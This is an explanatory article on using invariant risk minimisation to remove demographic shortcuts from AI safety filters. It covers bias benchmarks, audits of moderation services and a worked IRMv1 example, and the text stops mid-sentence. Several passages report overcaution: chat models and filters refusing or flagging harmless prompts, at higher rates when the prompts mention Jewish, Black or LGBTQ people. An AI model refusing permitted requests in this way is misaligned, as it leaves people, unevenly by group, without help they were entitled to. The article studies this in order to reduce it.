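# Invariant risk minimisation for removing demographic shortcuts from AI safety filters when group labels are missing

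## Why would a safety filter flag harmless text from some groups more often?

A safety filter is a classifier that marks prompts, AI models' replies or online posts as harmful, so that the company running it can block them, reroute them or have a person review them. Filters can flag harmless text more often when it mentions a minority or uses a minority's dialect. One common cause is a demographic shortcut, which is a cue to a social group, such as the word "gay", that the classifier uses as evidence of harm because the two were correlated in its training data.

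Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method from 2019, is a possible remedy. Developers divide the training data into several "environments", such as one per internet forum, and train the classifier to rely only on features whose relation to the label holds in all of them. If the word "gay" is strongly correlated with abuse on one forum but barely on another, the classifier should learn not to treat it as evidence of abuse. Somebody has to define the environments, but filter developers seldom have group labels, which record the social group a text mentions or its author belongs to. Without these labels, an algorithm has to guess the environments from the data.

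### From score to consequence

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a typical filter. A developer submits a text, and the model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, hate and violence. A higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category. Developers can also set their own threshold and treat every text above it as harmful. They may then hide the text, queue it for a human moderator or act against the account. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

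In a chatbot the consequence can be milder. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that screen for dangerous biology requests. When one flags a request, a less capable model answers instead of Fable 5. The user sees a notice of the switch and can report a wrong block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic at first deliberately made the classifier broad enough to flag almost every biology question. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier with a narrower definition, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. Those false alarms were related to subject matter rather than demographic group, but they show that the number of mistakes is partly a company's choice.

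A false flag is a harmless text that the filter marks as harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it marks in this way, and one can compute it for each group separately:

false positive rate for group g = flagged harmless texts of group g ÷ all harmless texts of group g

A group's false positive rate is the share of its harmless texts that the filter wrongly flags, so appearing in many abusive comments does not by itself raise the group's rate.

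Whether a high flag rate hurts anyone depends on what happens to flagged text. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical filter that scores comments too high when they contain the word "gay". If a website deletes every comment above the threshold, people will find it harder to discuss any topic where the word comes up naturally. If moderators read every comment before publication and use the scores only to decide which to read first, comments with the word may appear sooner, while other comments wait longer.

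### How a word becomes evidence of harm

Dixon and his co-authors, who worked at Google's Jigsaw unit, had found this problem in their own classifier. They trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

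The word counts explained the uneven flagging. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in a held-out sample were toxic, so by a rough calculation (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005), nearly 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, six times the average. The imbalance varied a lot by word. "Homosexual" was four times as frequent in toxic comments as overall, "black" was only slightly more frequent, and "atheist" was no more frequent.

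Ordinary training turns such an imbalance into a rule. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it consists in choosing the classifier f with the smallest average error on the pooled data:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless), n is the number of texts, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The formula does not distinguish cues that make a text abusive from cues that merely tend to accompany abuse, so training tends to make the filter use either kind if it lowers the average error. Dixon and colleagues point out that their network could in principle use context, but that with too few harmless examples of a word, no error signal would force it to.

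In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) report that in CivilComments, a large public collection of comments on news articles, about 28% of the comments about Black people were labelled toxic, against about 11% of comments overall. Suppose that a classifier could see only whether a comment mentions Black people. With the usual logarithmic penalty, ERM would train it to give a score of about 0.28 to comments that do and roughly 0.11 to the rest. Mentioning Black people would therefore roughly triple the predicted odds that a comment is toxic.

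With a threshold of 0.5, the mention alone doesn't get a comment flagged. But if the classifier also responds to an irritated tone, and that tone multiplies the odds by four, an irritated comment about parking scores 0.33 and passes, while an equally irritated comment about Black people scores 0.61 and gets flagged. This arithmetic assumes that the two cues work independently, which they may not in a real classifier. About 72% of the comments about Black people were harmless, and the shortcut makes the filter more likely to flag them wrongly.

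Word counts show only that identity terms and toxicity were correlated. Dixon and colleagues also tested whether the imbalance caused the false flags. They added 4,620 sentences containing the affected words to the training data, enough to bring each word's toxic share into line with the average for comments of similar length. The sentences came from Wikipedia articles, which are nearly always harmless. A control version of the classifier was trained with the same number of randomly chosen article texts instead. They tested the classifiers on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", half of them toxic. The sum of the differences between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate fell by about 29% with the targeted sentences and rose slightly with the random texts. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The imbalance was therefore a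 cause of the false flags, though a large part of the gap remained after the correction.

Jigsaw made the same correction to Perspective, its public toxicity service, which is due to close at the end of 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) compared versions from before and after the correction on the artificial sentences. They estimated how often a harmless sentence with a given identity word scores lower than a toxic sentence without it. For "homosexual", the rate rose from 43%, below the 50% expected by chance, to 91%. On real comments, the improvement was clear for short texts but much smaller across all lengths.

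Developers still use later versions of this idea. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that its moderation models may be biased with respect to demographic attributes, because training data commonly are. OpenAI's partial remedy is a set of sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which count as hateful when the subject is a demographic group and safe when it is an object such as a "black blanket". Adding 69,000 such sentences raised an earlier model's detection score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, but that score doesn't measure how evenly the model's mistakes are spread across groups.

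Language models still make such errors. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flag a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refuses 16.32% of harmless prompts that refer to Jewish people.

A shortcut can also fail in ways that average accuracy on the training data doesn't show. Adragna and colleagues give the example of a white supremacist forum, where a mention of a racial minority may predict toxicity very well. The association is probably far weaker on a forum that welcomes such minorities, so a filter that relies on it will make mistakes there. IRM uses these differences between forums in how well a cue predicts toxicity to identify shortcuts.

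### Mention, dialect and author

A text can be connected to a social group in different ways that are easily confused. It may mention the group, use a dialect common in the group whatever its subject, or have an author who belongs to the group, even if nothing in the words shows it. For example, a woman who posts about her brother's wedding to another man mentions gay people without being a gay man. A Black author's post about football in standard English may contain no evidence of the author's race for a classifier to use.

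*WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for classifiers that meet data unlike their training data, distinguishes bias linked to who a comment mentions from bias linked to who wrote it. Its version of CivilComments concerns mentions, and the aim is a model that does not associate being Black with toxicity, no matter who wrote the comment. *WILDS* treats differences by author as a related but separate problem and lists language tools that do worse on African-American Vernacular English than on Standard American English, for instance at parsing sentences or recognising which language a text is in. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) call skewed results for texts with identity terms "explicit" bias, as distinct from the "implicit" bias they study.

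The main datasets record, at best, which groups a comment mentions. Raters judged the toxicity of the Wikipedia comments but not which groups they mentioned, so Dixon and colleagues had to search for mentions using a hand-made list of 51 identity terms. CivilComments includes human judgements about mentions. Neither dataset has labels for dialect or the author's group. An improvement on CivilComments therefore applies to comments that mention, say, Black people. It doesn't establish how the filter treats comments by Black people, because people can write in a group's dialect without naming the group.

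### CivilComments and worst-group accuracy

Most experiments with IRM on toxic text use CivilComments. Borkan and colleagues paid raters to judge the toxicity of 1.8 million comments from online forums. For about 450,000 of these, raters also chose from a list which identities, such as genders or races, the comment refers to. Raters can catch phrases that a word search would miss, like "same-sex marriage". The researchers used a model to pick some of the 450,000 so that raters would see identity content often. The subset is therefore not a representative sample of online talk, which may be why Adragna and colleagues report that 11% of comments are toxic, compared with 8% in the full collection. Each comment has a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and experimenters usually count 0.5 and above as toxic.

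The *WILDS* version keeps only comments with identity labels, with 269,038 for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. All comments on the same article stay in the same set. It merges the finer categories into eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Dividing each identity into toxic and harmless comments gives 16 groups. The groups overlap, since a comment about a Muslim woman counts under both Muslim and female. Comments that mention none of the eight identities belong to no group.

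Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the 16 groups. The groups are split by label as well as identity because accuracy per identity would hide differences in the type of error. For example, a classifier could be right on 85% of the comments about Christians and 85% of those about Muslims, yet err mostly by missing abuse in one case and by flagging harmless remarks in the other.

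*WILDS* trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with ERM and got 92.2% average accuracy but only 56.0% on the worst group, toxic comments that mention other religions. The model missed more than two fifths of these comments, so the gap reflects missed abuse rather than false flags. ERM does better on harmless comments overall because they are the large majority. A method can therefore raise worst-group accuracy on this benchmark by catching more abuse, without reducing false flags on harmless comments.

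Looking at the harmless comments separately reveals the false flags. The error rates below are calculated from the *WILDS* accuracies for models trained without identity labels and with the loss balanced between toxic and harmless comments. The first column of figures comes from the group sizes in the test data.

| Group mentioned | Toxic share of comments | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
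|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 28.2% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Male | 15.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 7.4% | 30.8% |

The false positive rate almost always rises with the toxic share, as one would expect if the classifier treats a mention of a group as evidence of toxicity. It flags harmless comments about Black people nearly four times as often as harmless comments about Christians. The rate for comments about White people is almost as high, so this kind of shortcut doesn't affect only minorities. The pattern doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, because comments about race may be harder to judge, or raters may disagree about them more, and either would also raise the error rate. *WILDS* warns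 that groups can differ in noise and difficulty.

### Why nobody recorded the groups

The most obvious reason group labels are missing is that adding them takes a lot of work. Even in CivilComments, which was built to measure bias, about three quarters of the comments have no identity labels. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe hand labelling as slow and resource-intensive for toxicity alone, and every question about identity adds to the work.

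Privacy is another obstacle to obtaining group labels. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) lists it alongside attributes that are hard to define or impossible to collect. OpenAI trains its moderation model partly on de-identified real-world data, which protects users but makes it unlikely that the data still contains anything about the author's group. The law can also restrict the collection of data on race, religion or sexual orientation.

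And a list of groups covers only those its makers thought of and had enough examples for. OpenAI's definition of hate includes attacks based on nationality and caste, but Borkan and colleagues gave their raters neither option. *WILDS* combines Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists as "other religions" to get groups large enough to measure, and leaves out mental illness for lack of data. These gaps matter when the remedy depends on the list. In the short comments that Borkan and colleagues tested, the groups that did not benefit from Perspective's correction, such as Black and Asian people, were ones for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. In 2017, Dixon and colleagues had already suggested, as a next step, finding the affected terms automatically or reducing the bias without any list of terms.

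## How large are the differences in filters now in use?

The best measurements come from two audits of commercial moderation services, and both found LGBTQ people among the worst affected groups. Both audits tested OpenAI models older than the omni-moderation model described above, so the figures may not hold for OpenAI's current filter. Other researchers have measured refusals by chat models or the filtering of training data, which can also disadvantage a group, but their results are weaker evidence about separate safety filters. Few published studies report false positive rates by identity or dialect for guard models, which are safety filters built from language models.

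### Commercial moderation services

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared the services of OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai. They used comments from the collection that Borkan and colleagues had labelled, keeping only those with a single identity label. For each attribute they compared one majority group with all the other groups combined. For sexual orientation, for example, they compared comments about heterosexual people with comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people and other orientations. Their main measure was the demographic parity gap:

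gap = | share of minority-group comments flagged − share of majority-group comments flagged |

OpenAI's service had the largest gaps, and all four services had their largest gap for sexual orientation. OpenAI's gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. For comments that mentioned both a gender and a sexual orientation, the orientation gap rose to 17.1 points. Google's gaps were almost as small as those of a coin toss, which Achara and Chhabra included as a fair baseline.

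This measure is flawed because it counts correct flags as well as false ones. In the CivilComments test data, 31.5% of the comments about Black people are toxic, against 9.4% of those about Christians, so a filter that made no mistakes would have a gap of 22 percentage points between these groups. Flagging comments by coin toss would produce no gap, but it would flag half of all harmless comments. Achara and Chhabra partly corrected for this by repeating the comparison on comments that another classifier had rated as negative towards the group, but negative comments aren't always toxic.

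Google's small gaps are also weak evidence of fairness because its service flagged the largest share of comments. Achara and Chhabra counted a comment as unsafe if any of Google's 16 category scores reached 0.5, and some of those categories, such as health, politics and religion, are ordinary topics. When they raised the threshold to 0.7, Perspective's gaps shrank and Google's grew.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, measured false flags directly. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Perspective, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The table shows error rates on two of their four datasets: CivilComments, where the abuse is mostly explicit, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of real posts where it is often only implied. They used only those CivilComments comments that all raters had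 labelled the same way, so the services probably do worse on disputed ones.

| Service | CivilComments: harmless flagged | CivilComments: harmful missed | Bias corpus: harmless flagged | Bias corpus: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
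| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

On CivilComments, Google's service flagged harmless comments nearly 18 times as often as Perspective did. A website's choice of service can therefore affect its users more than differences in how any one service treats demographic groups.

For individual groups, Hartmann and colleagues mainly reported the chance that a filter scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one, in a sample where half the texts concern the group. On CivilComments, OpenAI's service reached 83% for disabled people but only 73% for Black people and 72% for LGBTQ people. Amazon and Perspective did better overall but had similar gaps of 8 to 11 points. The most extreme result came from ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged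 at least 185 harmless texts.

Comments about some groups may be harder to judge, so Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of the identity word by swapping it for a majority counterpart and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. They tested 25,738 pairs of sentences based on the templates of Dixon and colleagues, and 9,190 pairs based on real social media posts. Averaged across the services, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 and "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42.

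All five services gave higher scores to LGBTQ terms than to their heterosexual counterparts. The word "gay" added 0.24 on average, enough to lift a sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. The label "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05. Words for Latino people often scored lower than words for white people. The size of the shortcut therefore depends on the word as well as the group, as expected from the word counts of Dixon and colleagues.

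OpenAI's service was the least biased in this swap test, although it did worst in the other audit. The two results are compatible because Achara and Chhabra compared different comments, which can differ in toxicity as well as in the group they mention, whereas a swap changes only the identity word. The swap test is therefore better evidence of a demographic shortcut, but it doesn't show how many harmless comments the shortcut pushes over the threshold.

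Hartmann and colleagues also read 928 false flags, using estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. They attributed between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of them to a neutral mention of a group. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7%, reclaimed slurs for up to 10%, and counter-speech, which quotes or opposes hate, for 6% to 9%. They disagreed with the dataset on 2% to 13%, judging the text to be hateful. Identity words may also have contributed to false flags in the other categories, but a method that removed only the effect of neutral mentions would probably leave most of the false flags in place.

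### Refusals by chat models

A chat model can refuse a harmless request without any separate filter. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* covers 21 open-weight models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same dataset.

As with the moderation services, the differences between models were larger than those between groups. On a set of harmless prompts that look risky, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7%. Yet Airavata also gave harmful answers to 9% of the hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any combination of model and group. Across the 21 models, refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with complying with harmful ones.

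Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether stating an identity has the same effect as writing in a dialect. They asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences. Some prompts included a short profile, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no profile but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused. With Gemma, a Black profile raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with a white one, and a Singaporean profile lowered it by 1.8 points. When the instruction was in dialect instead, the paper's statistical model predicted almost no refusals. A stated identity may thus be a cue for refusal, much as an identity word can be a cue for toxicity.

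Their raw counts make the result look less dramatic. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to answer were explicit refusals, and the white profile led to more of those than any other. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Some of these may have been misunderstandings, since the prompts were sentence fragments. The Black profile led to 630 evasions. The instruction in African American Vernacular English led to far fewer, 116, which was slightly more than the 95 for the instruction in standard English without a profile. Singaporean English led to only 16.

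The dialect in this experiment was a single artificial sentence followed by standard English, so the result gives no reason to think that separate filters treat dialect speakers well. Haq and Saldías also cite earlier work in which harmful-content classifiers flagged African American English disproportionately.

### Filters for training data

Developers also filter the texts used to train language models. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language texts lower average scores, which makes removal more likely. The researchers compared average scores, not the share of texts each filter would remove, so the study does not give false positive rates.

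One simple filter, a list of offensive words used to clean the web corpus C4, removed about 37% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American Language but only about 8% of all documents. It reduced the number of documents identified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, and the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. Some of the removed texts were offensive, so not all of the removals were mistakes.

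The dialect labels raise a larger doubt. The documents' dialect had not been recorded, so Deas and colleagues used a classifier trained on Twitter posts. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the misidentified texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The test of the 16 filters used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so some of the low scores may reflect keyword lists rather than dialect. Any proxy for a missing group label can introduce similar errors.

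If developers remove harmless dialect texts, models trained on the remaining data have fewer examples of the dialect in harmless use. In experiments by Dixon and colleagues, a shortage of harmless examples caused false flags on texts containing "gay". The shortage could plausibly have the same effect on dialect texts, but this study did not test this.

### Guard models and missed harm

Comparisons of guard models usually report an overall F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts the model catches. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compared their own guard model with six others, including Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Average F1 on harmful prompts ranged from 69.6 for ShieldGemma-27B to 89.4 for PolyGuard. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models and reported separate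 scores for English and Chinese. Llama Guard 4 scored 69 on English prompts and 57 on Chinese ones, while the largest Qwen3Guard scored 87 on English and 92 on Chinese. The prompts in the two languages were not translations of each other, so part of the difference may come from their content. Neither comparison gives results by social group or dialect, so they don't show whether a model with a high F1 score concentrates its false flags on texts about one minority.

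There is more evidence about languages, and much of it concerns harm that the models miss. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, wrote requests for articles containing false claims and translated them into eight languages. They tested Llama Guard on more than 80,000 versions in each language. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the English requests but only 9.1% of the same requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language. It flagged 42.2% in Nepali and 50.3% in Urdu, so it did not do worse in every language with little training data. The rate was low even in English partly because the model's harm categories include defamation but don't clearly cover some other false claims, such as those about national employment figures.

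In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing more familiar kinds of harm in ten African languages. Grok 3, a language model, generated two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario, and three native speakers labelled every prompt. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score of 53.1% or less, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Larger models weren't necessarily better, as the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma outperformed the 27-billion one.

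Although a language is not a social group, a filter that misses most harmful Igbo requests gives less protection to people who write in Igbo. Such a filter may also flag few harmless Igbo texts, so it would look good to someone who checked only its false positive rate. The *WILDS* results above show a similar tension within English. The classifier flagged harmless comments about Black people far more often than harmless comments about Christians, but it missed toxic comments about Black people less often. If a developer equalised the false positive rates by raising the threshold for comments about Black people, the filter would miss more of the abuse aimed at them.

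## What does invariant risk minimisation do, step by step?

Raising the threshold for comments about one group leaves the shortcut inside the classifier, and the developer has to know which comments mention the group. IRM instead changes what the classifier learns. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), where they object to the usual practice of collecting data from several sources and shuffling it together. Shuffling discards information that IRM needs about how correlations differ between sources.

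### One classifier for every environment

IRM treats a filter as two parts. The representation, Φ, turns a text into numbers that describe it. The classifier, w, turns those numbers into a prediction. In a neural network, w could be the last layer and Φ everything before it. IRM aims to find a Φ for which the same w is the best classifier in every environment.

Suppose the environments are two forums, and Φ's output includes whether a comment mentions a minority. A developer could train one classifier w on the first forum and another on the second. If mentions coincide with abuse more often on the second forum, its w will give them more weight, so no single w is best for both. If Φ drops the information about mentions, the two classifiers may be the same.

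With the usual logarithmic loss, the best classifier gives each comment a score equal to the share of harmful comments among those that Φ describes in the same way. The requirement is therefore that this share be equal in any two environments, e₁ and e₂:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂] for every description h that occurs in both

Here y is 1 for a harmful comment and 0 for a harmless one, so the expected value E is simply the share that is harmful. A useless representation can pass this test. If half the comments on each forum are harmful, a Φ that describes every comment identically satisfies the equation, as Creager and colleagues note for trivial representations in general. IRM therefore also requires a low loss. Writing Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, also called the risk, the full problem is:

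minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier w′ gives a lower Rₑ(w′∘Φ)

The notation w∘Φ means "apply Φ, then w".

### Why the problem is hard, and how IRMv1 gets round it

This is a two-level problem because the constraint itself contains minimisations. Checking a single candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier on top of it separately for each environment. Training a neural network changes Φ many thousands of times, and every change would require another check.

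Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty that grows as w moves away from being optimal in an environment. They found that the obvious penalty, the distance between w and that environment's own best classifier, works badly. As Φ shrinks the signal from the shortcut towards zero, the environment's best classifier compensates by multiplying the signal by an ever larger number. The distance therefore grows as Φ approaches the desired representation and drops suddenly when Φ reaches it, so it can't guide a method that improves Φ in small steps.

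"Invariant Risk Minimization" uses the gradient instead, which is the rate at which the loss changes with w. For the usual losses and a linear w, the gradient is zero exactly when w is optimal. It also changes smoothly as Φ changes.

One loophole remained. Halving every number in Φ and doubling w leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the penalty smaller, and repeating this would push the penalty towards zero without removing any shortcut. The remedy was to fix w. Since Φ can absorb any rescaling, the value hardly matters, and the simplest choice is the number 1. Φ then does all the work and produces the prediction itself, in the form of a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds that the comment is harmful. The result is IRMv1, the version that people use in practice:

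minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (gradient of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The classifier w, which is always 1, serves to test whether the filter's confidence suits each forum. Multiplying all logits by a number slightly above 1 makes the filter more confident about every comment, and a number slightly below 1 makes it less confident. If either change would lower the loss on one forum, the filter's confidence doesn't suit that forum, and the gradient there isn't zero. The penalty changes only Φ. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) stress in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that w is a dummy and not a part of the model to train.

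The weight λ sets the trade-off between invariance and accuracy. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training (ERM). As λ grows, the solution's gradient in every environment gets closer to zero. Useful values depend on the data and the loss. Grunenwald and colleagues tried values from 50 to 125 and settled on 100. The short example program published by Arjovsky and colleagues weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the loss. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) knew of no principled way to choose λ (*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*).

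A training step runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of comments from each forum and computes their logits with Φ.
2. It multiplies the logits by w = 1 and computes each forum's average loss.
3. It splits each forum's batch in two, computes the gradient with respect to w on each half and multiplies the two results. Squaring a single noisy estimate would make the penalty too large on average, and the product of two independent estimates avoids this.
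4. It adds λ times these products to the losses and adjusts Φ to lower the total.

The program needs to know which forum each training comment came from. The finished filter needs only the text.

IRMv1 is looser than the original problem. It checks only the overall scale of the logits in each environment, so a classifier can pass while still relying on a shortcut, as Kamath and colleagues show with simple counterexamples. The objective is also non-convex, so training can end in different solutions depending on where it starts.

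### Two forums, two cues

In this example, half of the comments on each of two forums are harmful. A filter can use two cues, hostile wording and an identity mention, each of which is either present or absent. Hostile wording matches the label 75% of the time on both forums, so it appears in 75% of the harmful comments and 25% of the harmless ones. An identity mention matches the label 80% of the time on forum 1 and 90% on forum 2. Among comments with the same label, the two cues are independent. Arjovsky and colleagues used the same rates in a test with images of digits, where the digit's colour corresponded to the identity mention.

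The simplest filters use one cue each. Such a filter gives a comment the logit +s if the cue is present and −s if it is absent. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1. If the cue agrees with the label at rate p, the average loss with the logits multiplied by w is:

R(w) = −p · ln σ(ws) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − σ(ws))

Its gradient at w = 1 is:

s · (σ(s) − p)

The gradient is zero when the filter's confidence σ(s) matches the cue's real reliability p.

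On the pooled data, the mention agrees with the label 85% of the time, so ERM sets σ(s) = 0.85, which makes s about 1.735. The filter is then too confident on forum 1, where the gradient is 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 0.087, and not confident enough on forum 2, where it is about −0.087. These gradients cancel on the pooled data, so ordinary training leaves s unchanged. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, which gives a total of about 0.0150. For the wording filter, σ(s) = 0.75 is correct on both forums, so both gradients are zero.

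| | Mention filter | Wording filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, forums 1 and 2 together | 85% | 75% |
| Loss on forum 1 | 0.509 | 0.562 |
| Loss on forum 2 | 0.336 | 0.562 |
| Sum of the two losses | 0.845 | 1.125 |
| Sum of the squared gradients | 0.0150 | 0 |
| Accuracy on a new forum with 10% agreement | 10% | 75% |

ERM selects the mention filter because its summed loss is about 0.279 lower. IRMv1 adds 0.0150 × λ to the mention filter's total and nothing to the wording filter's, so it selects the wording filter once λ exceeds about 18.6.

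The last row of the table describes a forum where a mention agrees with the label only 10% of the time. This could happen if members of a minority talk among themselves there and most of the abuse is about something else. The mention filter misclassifies 90% of comments on this forum, while the wording filter is as accurate as before.

The next table shows false flags, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Harmless comments | Flagged by the mention filter | Flagged by the wording filter |
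|---|---|---|
| With a mention | 100% | 25% |
| Without a mention | 0% | 25% |
| All on forum 1 | 20% | 25% |
| All on forum 2 | 10% | 25% |
| All on the new forum | 90% | 25% |

The wording filter treats harmless comments alike whether or not they mention the group. But on the two training forums, it flags more harmless comments overall than the mention filter does. A company that looked only at the total number of false flags on its existing forums would conclude that IRM had made the filter worse.

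### How much of the shortcut remains

A real filter can combine both cues, in which case ERM adds their logits, 1.735 for the mention and 1.099 for the wording. When the cues conflict, the mention outweighs the wording, so the combined filter flags exactly what the mention filter flags. Kamath and colleagues worked through the same case with squared error instead of the logarithmic loss. The ERM predictor's yes-or-no decisions followed the shortcut, while the IRM predictor's followed the stable cue.

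With the logarithmic loss, one can calculate the best two-cue filter for different values of λ. The table gives its scores.

| Comment | λ = 0 (ERM) | λ = 100 | Very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile wording and a mention | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Mention only | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Hostile wording only | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Somewhere a little above λ = 20, the wording replaces the mention as the main factor determining which comments the filter flags. But the mention still affects the score a lot at λ = 100, where a comment without hostile wording scores 0.35 if it mentions the group and 0.09 if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.5 the filter flags neither, but a cautious company with a threshold of 0.3 would flag every harmless comment that mentions the group.

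The filter still uses some of the shortcut at any finite λ here. Suppose a filter ignores mentions, and we then give them a tiny weight ε. The loss falls roughly in proportion to ε, because mentions help to predict the label on both forums. The penalty is a square, so it rises only in proportion to ε². For a small enough ε, the drop in loss is always larger than the rise in the penalty term.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, used mathematics from the physics of magnets to study this kind of behaviour. They distinguish penalties that remove a shortcut at some finite strength from penalties that only shrink it. In their simplest model, the second kind divides the shortcut's weight by a number that grows with the penalty's strength, so the weight approaches zero without reaching it. A developer who uses IRMv1 should expect a weaker shortcut and needs to check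 whether the remaining shortcut still pushes harmless comments over the threshold.

### Two related objectives

Other methods also compare losses across parts of the data, but they put a different demand on the filter. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes V-REx, which penalises differences in average loss between environments:

minimise over f: Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

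Here f is the whole filter, m is the number of environments, Var is the variance of their losses, and β plays the role of λ. V-REx equalises the filter's loss across environments, whereas IRM equalises what a given description of a comment implies about harm. In the two-forum example, both methods lead to the wording filter. The mention filter's losses differ (0.509 and 0.336) and the wording filter's are equal, so V-REx selects the wording filter once β exceeds about 37. The loss on forum 2 then rises from 0.336 to 0.562. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* accepts such increases in the easiest environment in exchange for doing well on unfamiliar data.

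The two methods differ when one forum is harder to classify. Suppose it has many borderline comments, for which even a perfect filter could do no better than give a score of 0.5. The filter's loss would be higher on that forum even if it used no shortcut. V-REx would still penalise the difference, and could make the filter worse on the easier forum to make the losses more equal. IRM would not penalise the difference as long as a score of 0.5 meant the same on both forums.

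Group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large neural networks, minimises the loss of the worst-off group g:

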